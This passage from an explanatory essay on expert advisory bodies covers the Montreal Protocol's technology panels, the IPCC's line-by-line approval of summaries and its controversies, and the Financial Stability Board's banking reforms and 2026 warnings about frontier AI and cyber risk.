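This sequence is only weak evidence that the reports influenced decisions, because they come out so often that almost any decision would follow one. An episode outside the regular cycle is better evidence. In 2018 scientists at NOAA reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas used in making foam, were rising when they should have been falling. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the Chinese government cracked down on illegal production. NOAA reports that emissions then fell substantially, but because of gaps in monitoring, no one can tell whether all the unexpected emissions have stopped.

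### Engineers who knew what would work

In the 1980s, producers and users of CFCs often told governments that particular uses had no practical substitute. Neither ministers nor atmospheric scientists could check these claims. The technology panel therefore recruited engineers from the companies that used the chemicals and put them on committees for each use, such as refrigeration, foams, solvents and firefighting.

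Electronics makers, for instance, cleaned circuit boards with a solvent called CFC-113, and demand for it was growing fast. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced that a solvent derived partly from orange peel could replace CFC-113 for much of this cleaning. Engineers on the solvents committee compared such methods and found that some factories could change their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. Fire-protection specialists noticed that users released a lot of halon, an ozone-destroying gas in extinguishers, during tests and training, and could stop doing so without a substitute. In 1989 the technology panel concluded that the world could cut its use of the main CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. The following year, governments adopted a full phase-out by 2000.

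Relying on industry for this advice was risky because an engineer might protect an employer by exaggerating the difficulty of a change, or promote a substitute that the employer sold. The panel's members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their companies, and they must disclose their interests. In 2012, governments strengthened the rules on disclosure and recusal.

The mix of members probably helps more than the forms do. A user of a chemical wants a cheap replacement, while rival suppliers each want to sell their own. If one of them makes a false technical claim, another member has the knowledge and a reason to object. Companies also learn a lot by sending good engineers, so the panels can more easily attract experts that a government could not afford to hire.

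This worked less well in the committee on methyl bromide, a pesticide, which spent years in disputes between experts close to the growers who used it and experts who favoured alternatives. Soil and pests differ from farm to farm, so a successful trial in one place was less conclusive than a successful test on a circuit board.

The panel also tries to stay out of policy. At a July 2026 meeting, a panel member named Woodcock assured governments that the panel's advice was always policy-neutral, according to a record from the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. He added that regulators' decisions and delays could still affect which alternatives were available.

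### Why 1987, and why so fast afterwards

Peter Haas, an American political scientist, gave the best-known explanation in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). He credited an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and a commitment to acting on them. In his account, governments facing a complicated problem turn to these experts, who then shape policy from inside. Clark and colleagues cite Haas for the idea that such experts are useful to their governments partly because of their contacts with scientists abroad. That would help explain why officials who distrust foreign information accepted it on ozone.

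Haas's account fits the differences between countries. The network was strong in NASA, the EPA and the State Department, and weaker in London and Paris, where governments resisted regulation for longer. The account fits the timing less well. Many of the same experts had held similar views since the 1970s, but they had little success in Washington in the early 1980s, when the EPA's leaders were hostile to new regulation.

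In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the environmental policy scholar Edward Parson argued that scientists' agreement had little effect on negotiations until an authoritative assessment stated it in a form that opponents could not plausibly reject. On this view, the talks began to move in 1986 because the joint assessment had just appeared. After 1989, the technology panel kept showing that deeper cuts were feasible, so governments kept bringing the deadlines forward. But the assessment, the discovery of the ozone hole and the renewed growth in CFC sales all came within about two years, which makes their effects hard to separate.

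A third group of scholars thinks the treaty was simply a good bargain. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cites an EPA estimate that the Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided cancer deaths over more than a century. Even if no other country had acted, the same cuts would have been worth almost $1.4 trillion to Americans. Under the earlier model of warnings, a leader weighing that smaller benefit against the $21 billion cost should act if the danger had more than about a 1.5% chance of being real.

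These numbers make Reagan's choice look easy, and they explain why the United States pressed others to join. But they depend on the forecasts in the scientific assessments, so the cost–benefit argument is not a fully separate explanation. It also does not explain the delay. A similar calculation would presumably have favoured action in 1979 too, since the predicted ozone loss was higher then than in 1985.

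Cheap substitutes raise a similar problem. DuPont cut back its search for them around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty looked possible. That year it said substitutes could be ready in about five years, but that nobody would buy them without controls on CFCs because they would be more expensive. The prospect of a treaty therefore helped produce the substitutes that made the treaty cheap to comply with. Once DuPont decided to leave the CFC business, it had a commercial reason to want its competitors to leave too.

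Parson's account seems the most convincing on timing, especially after 1987, but the favourable economics were probably necessary. If replacing CFCs had cost a hundred times as much, the panels' scientific reports could have been the same but followed by much weaker controls.

### Results so far

Governments have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. WMO reports that levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen since 2000 by about a third relative to their level before the ozone hole appeared. The latest full scientific assessment is from 2022. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists an executive summary of the next one, with the full report due at the end of 2026.

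The 2022 assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, and cutting them avoids roughly 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century. That estimate is based on CFC emissions growing by 3 to 3.5% a year without the treaty, which the assessment describes as an extreme scenario.

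The size of the ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusual weather, and quotes a scientist's estimate that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

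In 2016 governments used the treaty to limit global warming by adopting the Kigali Amendment, which requires countries to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) by 80 to 85% over the following decades. HFCs had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They do little harm to ozone but can be powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the treaty's 198 members have ratified the amendment and that world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023. The amendment could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

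The panels have had less success where action is expensive or its scope is in dispute. The Protocol exempts chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption. Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026) puts the resulting delay in the ozone layer's recovery at about seven years. The 2022 assessment had already warned of a delay of almost four years. Governments nevertheless postponed a decision on these chemicals in November 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

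Nitrous oxide, which comes largely from farming, also destroys ozone, but the treaty does not control it. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed asking the panels for more information about the gas, then immediately withdrew the proposal. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes a heated debate anyway, in which some delegates argued that nitrous oxide was outside the Protocol's scope.

Funding is also contentious. Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil's HVACR sector* (2026) reports that the technology panel estimated developing countries would need $1.28 billion to $1.75 billion from the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, almost half of it left over from earlier years. At the same meeting they failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have few. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances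 as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing, and with fewer instruments the next illegal source of CFCs would be harder to find.

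## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change: reports that governments approve

When governments signed the Vienna Convention on ozone in 1985, Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme, hoped to get a climate treaty in the same way. Scientists meeting that year in Villach, Austria, concluded that greenhouse gases could cause the largest warming in human history in the first half of the twenty-first century. Tolba wrote to the US secretary of state, George Shultz, urging action. The American response led to the creation of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose members are governments, to review the science further.

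### Why governments wanted their own panel

*Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) traces the idea of an intergovernmental panel to a disagreement among American officials. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency were open to a treaty but thought governments should first help settle the science. The Energy Department rejected the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. The White House considered the evidence inconclusive and feared the cost of acting. An "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science suited all of them because officials would take part, the White House could postpone a decision, and a treaty would be easier to negotiate later if the findings were alarming.

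Some American officials also wanted to keep Tolba from dominating climate policy as he had dominated the ozone talks. *Origin and Design* (2022) suggests that the United States probably wanted more control over any discussion of cutting emissions.

Other governments had their own reasons to agree. They wanted a say because energy matters far more to most economies than CFCs did. The only existing alternative was a group of six experts whom three international organisations had chosen in 1986. It had no budget and no duty to report to any government. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist in the group, told an American colleague that many developing countries did not trust assessments made without their own scientists and policymakers. Bolin became the IPCC's first chairman when it met in November 1988.

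If the White House was hoping for a long delay, it didn't get one. The panel finished its first report in August 1990.

### From outline to approved summary

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to cut emissions. Each writes a report that can exceed 2,000 pages, with a much shorter "summary for policymakers".

The process starts with experts meeting to draft an outline, which governments then approve along with the schedule and budget. This step is already political. De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed even the term "fossil fuel" in an outline.

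Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. The bureau of each working group, a small team of scientists elected by governments, makes the final choice. Under the formal rules (IPCC, 2013), the bureau should aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of regions and sexes, and a mix of people with and without IPCC experience. Each author team should normally include at least two people from developing countries. The IPCC does not pay its authors.

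The authors send a first draft to outside experts and a second draft to both experts and governments. Two to four review editors per chapter oversee how the authors handle the comments. For the 2021 report on physical science, 234 authors handled about 78,000 comments. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies afterwards, so anyone can see what a government asked for at this stage.

The last step is line-by-line approval, which usually takes a week. Government delegates and the authors must agree on every sentence of the summary. The delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing the authors on a podium, and work through the text in tracked changes. If a few delegations object to a sentence, they may huddle with the authors at the back of the room. A wider dispute goes to a "contact group" with two delegates as co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing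 country. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak. These sessions can be chaotic. At the end of the 1990 meeting, according to a British diplomat quoted by Agrawala, delegates were shouting at each other around the podium at four in the morning.

IPCC (2024) explains that the authors are present to keep every change consistent with the full report. In practice, governments can hardly insert a claim that the authors reject, because the authors would protest publicly. Governments can more easily remove a true statement, since they can agree among themselves to delete it. The authors can still resist deletions. In 2014, delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice but became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign.

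Governments accept the full report without reviewing it sentence by sentence. Afterwards, the authors may change a chapter to match the approved summary. This rule invites suspicion. In 1996, industry groups accused one author of rewriting a chapter for political reasons after governments had met, though the author had followed the procedure.

### One sentence in Madrid

In November 1995, delegates met in Madrid to approve the summary of the second report on physical science. The 1990 report had said that scientists were unlikely to detect human influence on the climate with certainty for a decade or more. The authors now thought they could see it, and their draft described the influence as "appreciable".

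Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which feared for their oil sales, tried to weaken the text. The Independent's *Global warming is here, experts agree* reported that they relied heavily on briefings from two American lobbying groups that supported fossil fuels. The delegates argued for well over an hour about one sentence, which finally read, "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate." According to NCSE, an American science education group, they considered the "weight" and the "preponderance" of evidence before accepting the weaker "balance". They chose "suggests" over "indicates". Bolin talked privately with each faction as midnight approached, and the meeting settled on "discernible" to describe the influence.

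Kevin Trenberth, a climate scientist who attended the plenary, thought the chairman had panicked. In *Some impressions of the IPCC Working Group I 1995 Final Fifth Plenary*, he complained that the Saudi wording had prevailed in the last few hours despite overwhelming support for the alternatives.

The weaker sentence was still very useful to anyone who wanted a treaty, because the oil producers had agreed to it too. A government that disputed it later would have to explain why its delegates had accepted it. Tim Wirth, the chief American negotiator, argued that it was time to "put the science behind us" and commit to binding limits. At the same meeting, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait kept objecting to another sentence, and the other delegates planned a footnote naming them as dissenters. The two countries later had the footnote withdrawn, which suggests that open dissent embarrassed them.

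Approval does not always have this effect. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. The Trump administration then stated for the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Trump told reporters that he wanted to know which group had drawn up the report, although his own officials had been present when governments approved the summary.

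Governments are most likely to cut text that affects their negotiations. In Berlin in April 2014, they deleted much of a section on international cooperation. Stavins (2014), who had co-led the chapter on which the section was based, criticised the session in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* A follow-up post, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, explains that governments objected to passages they found inconsistent with their positions in the climate talks, but did not dispute the science. Governments also argued over a graph of emissions by countries' income level.

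Such cuts seem to be exceptions. Mach, Freeman and colleagues compared drafts of eight summaries from 2007 and 2014 and found that government review generally lengthened the text, often by 17% or more. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* reports that most of the summaries also became clearer. One of the researchers, Christopher Field, had helped lead the IPCC's work and so had some stake in the answer, but the finding fits the rest of the evidence. Leaders can learn from a summary how much the world is likely to warm, but less about whether past climate treaties worked.

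Agrawala suggested letting a large majority approve a summary. This would stop one or two governments from holding up the rest, but it would also leave the outvoted governments free to reject the result. In Madrid, the outvoted governments would probably have been the oil producers, whose agreement was the most surprising and so the most informative.

### From the reports to leaders' decisions

Agrawala distinguishes influence on outcomes, such as a treaty, from influence on the process by which governments reach decisions, including who takes part, what they accept as settled and how they measure emissions. He thinks the IPCC's main achievements were in influencing this process. For example, it helped develop the methods that countries use to calculate and report their emissions. This work attracted little attention, but it gave negotiators figures they could compare across countries.

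The 1990 report probably had both kinds of influence. It projected that the world would warm faster in the next century than at any time in the past 10,000 years. In May 1990, as the working group on physical science completed its part, Margaret Thatcher offered to return British carbon dioxide emissions to their 1990 level by 2005 if other countries did their share. In December the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate treaty. Leaders signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change at a summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992.

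Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired most of the negotiations, told Agrawala that the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC. He said that taking part in the IPCC had taught many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. Ripert had no scientific work of his own to defend, though he had chaired one of the IPCC's committees. The report had much less influence on the treaty's strength. President George H. W. Bush refused to accept binding limits on emissions, and the convention contained none.

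In a chapter of *Influence* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022), Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist say it is far too simple to match every IPCC report to an agreement, such as the second to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the fifth to the Paris Agreement of 2015. Too many other things affect climate policy, and governments also shape the reports they later respond to.

At the Paris conference in December 2015, for example, small island states wanted a limit of 1.5°C, while many larger countries preferred 2°C. The agreement mentioned both, and governments asked the IPCC to report by 2018 on what 1.5°C would mean. There was little research on the question at the time, so the request helped bring about new research as well as the report. The IPCC found that 2°C of warming would do considerably more damage than 1.5°C. To stay within 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the world would need to cut carbon dioxide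 emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

In Britain, it is unusually easy to trace how this report led to a leader's decision. A week after its release, ministers asked the government's statutory climate advisers whether to tighten the national target. The advisers recommended net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, and Theresa May's government made that target law in June 2019. As with Reagan and ozone, national advisers turned an international finding into a choice for a particular leader. The report was not the only influence, since large climate protests had taken place in central London that spring and May was about to leave office.

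Other governments resisted the same report. At the UN climate conference in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to "welcome" it, so the conference welcomed its "timely completion" instead.

### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The IPCC's most damaging mistake was in its 2007 report on impacts. One chapter stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the world kept warming at its current rate. Glaciers that large could not melt so quickly. The date came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article about one scientist's views.

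Reviewers had questioned the passage, and the Japanese government had asked how certain the claim was, but the writing team left it in. Ten years earlier, Agrawala had warned that writing teams could largely decide for themselves how to handle critical comments, and that nobody had the power to overrule them. Line-by-line approval did not help either, because the claim was in a chapter, not the summary.

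The IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, made things worse. When India's environment ministry published a paper in November 2009 that doubted the rapid melting, he dismissed it as "voodoo science". Two months later the IPCC admitted the error. India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, said the country could not rely on the IPCC alone and promoted a network of Indian scientists to do its own assessments. Hackers had also just released thousands of emails from climate scientists at a British university. Inquiries found no fraud in the emails, but critics could now cite them alongside the IPCC's error.

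In March 2010, Pachauri and the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council reported that August. The reviewers thought the process had worked well overall but found that the IPCC had reacted too slowly to the error. They also criticised the report on impacts for expressing high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to test. They recommended stronger review editors, clear rules on unpublished sources and conflicts of interest, and a limit of one assessment for the chairman and other senior figures.

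Governments adopted many of these ideas over the next two years, including a formal procedure for correcting errors and an executive committee that can act between full meetings. IPCC (2011) records further changes to reviews and approval sessions. No later error has done comparable harm, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that the reforms worked, because serious errors were rare before them too.

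### Slow, cautious and weighted towards rich countries

A full round of reports takes five to eight years, and negotiators have often wanted answers sooner. In 1994 Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, who then chaired the climate talks, joked that the IPCC had "Dr. Frankenstein Syndrome": it had helped create the convention, but when the convention began to walk and asked for food, the IPCC replied that it had its own programme of work. The IPCC has since produced more special reports on single questions, and the one on 1.5°C took less than three years from the request. An old report is also less of a problem for basic physics, where most findings change slowly, than for the price of solar panels.

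A second criticism is that the reports understate the danger. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues compared earlier projections with what had happened since. They argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", because the profession values restraint and punishes exaggeration more than understatement. The 2007 report, for instance, projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. Those figures left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, which scientists could not yet model. Many readers remembered only the numbers, although the report disclosed the omission.

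This caution comes from the scientists themselves, and the need for every government's agreement can add to it. In the earlier comparison of warning bodies, the IPCC would be closest to the reluctant one, which is persuasive when it warns but misses more of the severe cases. The bias doesn't affect every finding, however. The 1990 report's central projection of 0.3°C of warming per decade was higher than the roughly 0.2°C that followed, partly because emissions of some gases grew less than expected. The glacier date was a large exaggeration. The 2021 report was more open about the ice sheets, saying that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 was unlikely but that scientists could not rule it out if emissions were very high.

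Poorer countries' participation has grown faster than their influence. Agrawala counted 14 countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, at the first plenary meeting in 1988 and 98 in 1995. In the most recent full assessment, 44% of the authors first selected came from developing countries and former communist states. But these authors mostly review research from rich countries, because most research is done and published there.

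The gap can affect the findings. A draft for the 1995 report valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in poor ones when adding up the costs of climate change. Economists based such figures on what people could pay to reduce risks, but many delegates took them to mean that a poor person's death mattered a tenth as much as a rich person's. Governments refused to approve the report's summary in July 1995. A good argument for letting governments approve the summary is that delegates from poorer countries could stop it even though they could not supply the missing research.

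The most serious criticism is that this attention has not brought emissions down. The world released about two-thirds more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2025 than in 1990. The fair comparison, though, is with a world that had no IPCC. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, down from 3 to 3.5°C in projections from the time of the Paris conference. Nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the IPCC, since cheaper solar and wind power explain a lot of it. Agrawala compared climate with ozone and concluded that the positions of powerful governments and the strength of industries opposed to an agreement may matter more than the quality of an assessment.

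### The seventh report and the American withdrawal

By late 2026 governments had not agreed on when the next set of reports should appear. The Paris Agreement requires a "global stocktake" of countries' progress every five years, and the next one ends in late 2028. Small island states and many European governments want all three working groups to finish in time for it. Others, including India and Saudi Arabia, have argued for a slower schedule. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October, delegates narrowed the choices to the four below (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

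| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, so only the report on physical science would arrive before then under any of these options. The first and fourth options would still deliver all the reports before governments draw their political conclusions at the end of that year.

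Supporters of a slower schedule point out that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025 and that a faster schedule would leave less time for careful work. This is a reasonable concern, particularly for authors in countries with few climate researchers. But a late report could get much less attention, even if it is just as credible, and delay also suits any government that would rather not face new findings during the stocktake.

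The Addis Ababa meeting was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable, and the dispute had spread to the budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that some countries opposed budget proposals that seemed to favour one schedule. Without an approved budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have spent even the money it already had. At an online meeting in early December, governments put off the timetable again and agreed on a partial budget, which the chairman, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise". More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand that poor connections and unreliable electricity would make it hard for them to join. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten of them managed to join.

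In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the 1992 climate convention. His administration had already kept American officials away from an IPCC meeting in February 2025, and NASA had ended its support for the staff of one working group. Under the IPCC's rules, every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization is also a member of the IPCC, so in practice leaving means contributing no money and sending no delegates to take part in its decisions.

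The loss of money is serious because contributions are voluntary and the United States had long been among the largest donors. But other governments increased their payments when Trump cut American funding in his first term, and American scientists can still become authors through nominations from observer organisations. The withdrawal probably does more harm by weakening the IPCC's claim to speak for all governments. An American president can now dismiss a summary without having to explain why American delegates approved it. But the United States also loses the power to hold up approval of a sentence, which was one of its reasons for wanting an intergovernmental panel.

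The remaining governments can still block decisions, and they have delayed the seventh report more than the American withdrawal has. They will consider the timetable again at the next session, where it will still need everyone's agreement.

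## The Financial Stability Board: a technical body that reports to the G20

The members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) run central banks, finance ministries and regulators, so they can carry out much of its advice themselves, whereas the delegates who approve an IPCC summary usually have no power to close a coal plant. The FSB's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, had the same kind of members and still did little to prevent the financial crisis of 2008.

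The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors set up the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, after a currency crisis had spread through Asia and Russia had defaulted on its debt. Each regulator saw only part of the financial system, and the founders hoped that regulators who met regularly would notice dangers that each would miss alone. The Forum had a handful of staff in Basel, Switzerland, at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own.

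Economists at the BIS did notice the danger. In 2002 Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe reported that banking crises had often followed periods when credit and asset prices both rose far above their trends, even when inflation was low. The next year Borio and William White, who headed the bank's economics department, told central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that policymakers should restrain such booms early. In its June 2007 annual report, the BIS pointed out that hardly anyone had foreseen the Great Depression.

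Their audience had some reasons to doubt them. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve until 2006, thought central banks could not reliably identify a bubble and should instead limit the damage after it burst. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) wrote in April 2006 that banks had made the financial system more resilient by spreading credit risk among more investors. White and his colleagues had been warning for years while the world economy grew quickly, so a sceptic could easily have mistaken them for the eager body in the earlier example. They did not say when a crisis would come or which market it would start in.

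The BIS answered to central bank governors, and the Forum to the G7's finance ministers and governors, so presidents and prime ministers were hardly involved. When losses on American mortgages began to spread in 2007, the G7 asked the Forum for advice. The Forum delivered 67 recommendations in April 2008, five months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

### From Forum to Board

G20 leaders first met in Washington in November 2008. At their second summit, in London on 2 April 2009, they turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board.

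| | Forum in 2008 | Board in 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member countries and jurisdictions | 12 | 24 |
| Reports to | G7 finance ministers and central bank governors | G20 finance ministers and governors, and G20 leaders |
| Members' main duties | Share information and coordinate | Also adopt international financial standards and undergo peer review |

The Forum had just failed when leaders promoted it, but it already had a staff, a respected chairman in Mario Draghi, the governor of the Bank of Italy, and a list of reforms they could adopt at once. In Kingdon's terms, the crisis opened a policy window and the Forum had proposals ready.

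The new members included China, India and Brazil, which made it harder to dismiss the Board as a club of rich countries. The new reporting line mattered at least as much. The Board owed its access to leaders almost entirely to the crisis, since the Forum had no record of successful warnings.

### Influence without legal force

No treaty created the Board, and its charter states that it creates no legal rights or obligations. The Board decides by consensus. The BIS hosts the Board's secretariat of a few dozen people. The Board's chair has another full-time job, and the current chair, Andrew Bailey, is the governor of the Bank of England.

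Members' own staff do much of the Board's work. In 2026, for example, an official from Singapore led its project on the use of AI in finance, with help from the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the American securities regulator, according to *Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* (Bowman, 2026). This keeps the Board's costs low. It also means some of the officials who must apply a recommendation at home helped write it, so they are less likely to treat it as foreign advice.

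The chair sends a short letter, usually with reports attached, to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors before they meet. He also writes to the leaders before their summit, as Bailey did in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Leaders* (2025). The timing helps draw attention to the subject, because the readers are about to discuss it and agree a statement.

The Board cannot punish a member that ignores an agreed standard. It relies on progress reports, which show which members have fallen behind, and on peer review, in which officials from other members examine one country's rules or compare several countries on one subject. A critical report may embarrass a finance minister, but not enough to force compliance.

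Twice a year the Board and the IMF also hold an Early Warning Exercise, in which they privately brief ministers and governors on unlikely events that would do great damage. The secrecy is sensible, because a public warning that a bank might fail could make its depositors withdraw their money and cause the failure. But it also means that outsiders can't count the exercise's false alarms and misses. Ministers who attend could track these, but few stay in office long enough to learn much from them.

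### One reform from start to finish

Lehman's collapse had shown that when a very large bank is about to fail, governments must either rescue it with public money or let it fail and risk a panic. Lenders who expect a rescue charge the bank less, which encourages it to grow and take more risk. People call such a bank "too big to fail".

In September 2009 G20 leaders asked the Board to make proposals within about a year. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank regulation, devised a scoring method with five equally weighted parts: a bank's size, its links to other financial firms, its cross-border activity, its complexity, and how hard it would be to replace. In November 2011 the Board used this method to publish a list of 29 "global systemically important banks". Seventeen were European, eight American and four Asian. One of them, the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia, was already being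 broken up.

The new rules required the listed banks to hold extra capital, mostly money from shareholders and past profits, worth 1% to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets. This measure counts a risky loan more heavily than a safe government bond. The requirement took full effect in 2019.

Extra capital makes failure less likely, but someone still has to pay if a bank fails. In November 2015, when Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, was its chair, the Board set a standard for "total loss-absorbing capacity". It required the listed banks to have capital and certain kinds of long-term debt worth at least 16% of risk-weighted assets from 2019 and 18% from 2022. Regulators could write off the debt or turn it into shares if a bank failed. The capital and debt also had to equal at least 6.75% of a bank's total exposures, without risk weights, by 2022. Banks from emerging economies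 got more time to comply.

For example, a bank might have exposures of $1 trillion that count as $500 billion after risk weighting. The first test would require $90 billion and the second $67.5 billion, so the bank would need $90 billion. In principle, investors would absorb that much in losses before taxpayers paid anything. The Board estimated that the listed banks might together have to raise as much as €1.1 trillion to meet its request, which it had no legal authority to enforce.

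Most of the banks met it. In 2021 the Board found that the capital ratios of the largest banks had doubled since 2011. The Board cannot take credit for all of that, because the United States passed its main banking reform in 2010, and Britain and Switzerland had strong reasons of their own to act after rescuing large banks. The common standard probably made the most difference to governments that feared putting their own banks at a disadvantage, because each could accept a costly rule more easily if its rivals had accepted it too.

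The standard was tested hardest in March 2023, when the Swiss bank Credit Suisse nearly failed. Swiss authorities had a plan to impose losses on its bondholders, but the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, feared that using it would set off an international crisis. The authorities instead arranged a takeover by UBS, with large emergency loans and a state guarantee against some losses. Shareholders lost most of their money, and holders of about 16 billion Swiss francs of the riskiest bonds lost everything, but the bonds that were meant to absorb losses under the plan were untouched. UBS gave up the guarantee that August without having used it.

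The reforms therefore made the rescue cheaper for the public, but they did not give ministers enough confidence to do without one. A peer review in October 2026, listed in the Financial Stability Board's *Reports to the G20*, found that members still needed to improve the public funding that can temporarily support a large bank while regulators restructure it.

### Who is left out, and who falls behind

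The Board's 24 member countries and jurisdictions consult about 70 others through six regional groups, according to the Financial Stability Board (2026). Those others have no vote on the standards, and roughly half the world's countries are neither members nor consulted. Supporters can reply that the members are home to most of the institutions that could cause a global crisis. All but two of the banks on the 2011 list came from member countries. But a banking crisis also hurts countries with no large banks, which have little say in how much risk is acceptable.

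Members do not always keep their promises. In an October 2025 letter published by the Financial Stability Board (2025), Bailey told G20 ministers that members had fallen short of "full, timely and consistent implementation" of the reforms. His main example was Basel III, the bank capital rules that regulators first agreed in 2010 and some countries had still not finished implementing. He also wrote that the G20 would miss its 2027 targets for making cross-border payments cheaper and faster.

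Signs that the impetus for reform was weakening worried him more. One would expect this of an institution that got its authority from a crisis. In 2009 leaders had just seen banks collapse and voters lose their jobs. By 2025 many leaders had come to office long after the crisis, and some saw bank rules as an obstacle to growth.

The Board's agenda has changed with its members' politics. In July 2025 it paused policy work on climate risks after the United States turned against such work. For the American presidency of the G20 in 2026, it wrote principles for modernising financial regulation. The U.S. Treasury's *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026) looked forward to these principles and also called for less red tape. The Board has to answer questions from the governments it reports to, but if it also drops a subject when a powerful member loses interest, a pause in its work on a risk is weak evidence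 that the risk has passed.

### Bailey's letter on frontier AI

The Board published its first report on AI in finance in 2017. By October 2025 it had found that authorities' methods for monitoring AI were still at an early stage. On 10 June 2026 it proposed 12 "sound practices" to help senior managers adopt AI safely, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

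The practices are fairly undemanding. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, leads the committee that started the work. She stressed that the practices were not the only responsible way to use AI, that regulators should treat low-risk uses more lightly, and that small banks should not have to copy large ones. The practices may help a bank that wants to use AI to assess loans, for instance, but they do not govern when an AI company may release a model.

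Bailey went further in a letter to G20 ministers and governors, published on 31 August 2026 as they met in Asheville, North Carolina. According to the Board's summary of *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026), he warned that frontier AI might change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence across the whole financial system. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* reports that his previous two letters had concentrated on other subjects, including the Middle East conflict and private credit.

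Many banks depend on the same few suppliers of software and computing, so one weakness can affect all of them at once. Sarah Breeden, Bailey's deputy for financial stability, explained in June that repairs carry risks too, because attackers can study a software repair to find the flaw it fixes and then attack firms that have not installed it. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, asked whether banks should be able to take over each other's basic functions in an emergency, as Ukrainian banks had arranged to do in wartime. She also raised the idea of requiring key firms to be able to rebuild their main systems from "bare metal", meaning computers with nothing installed. Bailey's letter made such rebuilding a priority, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026).

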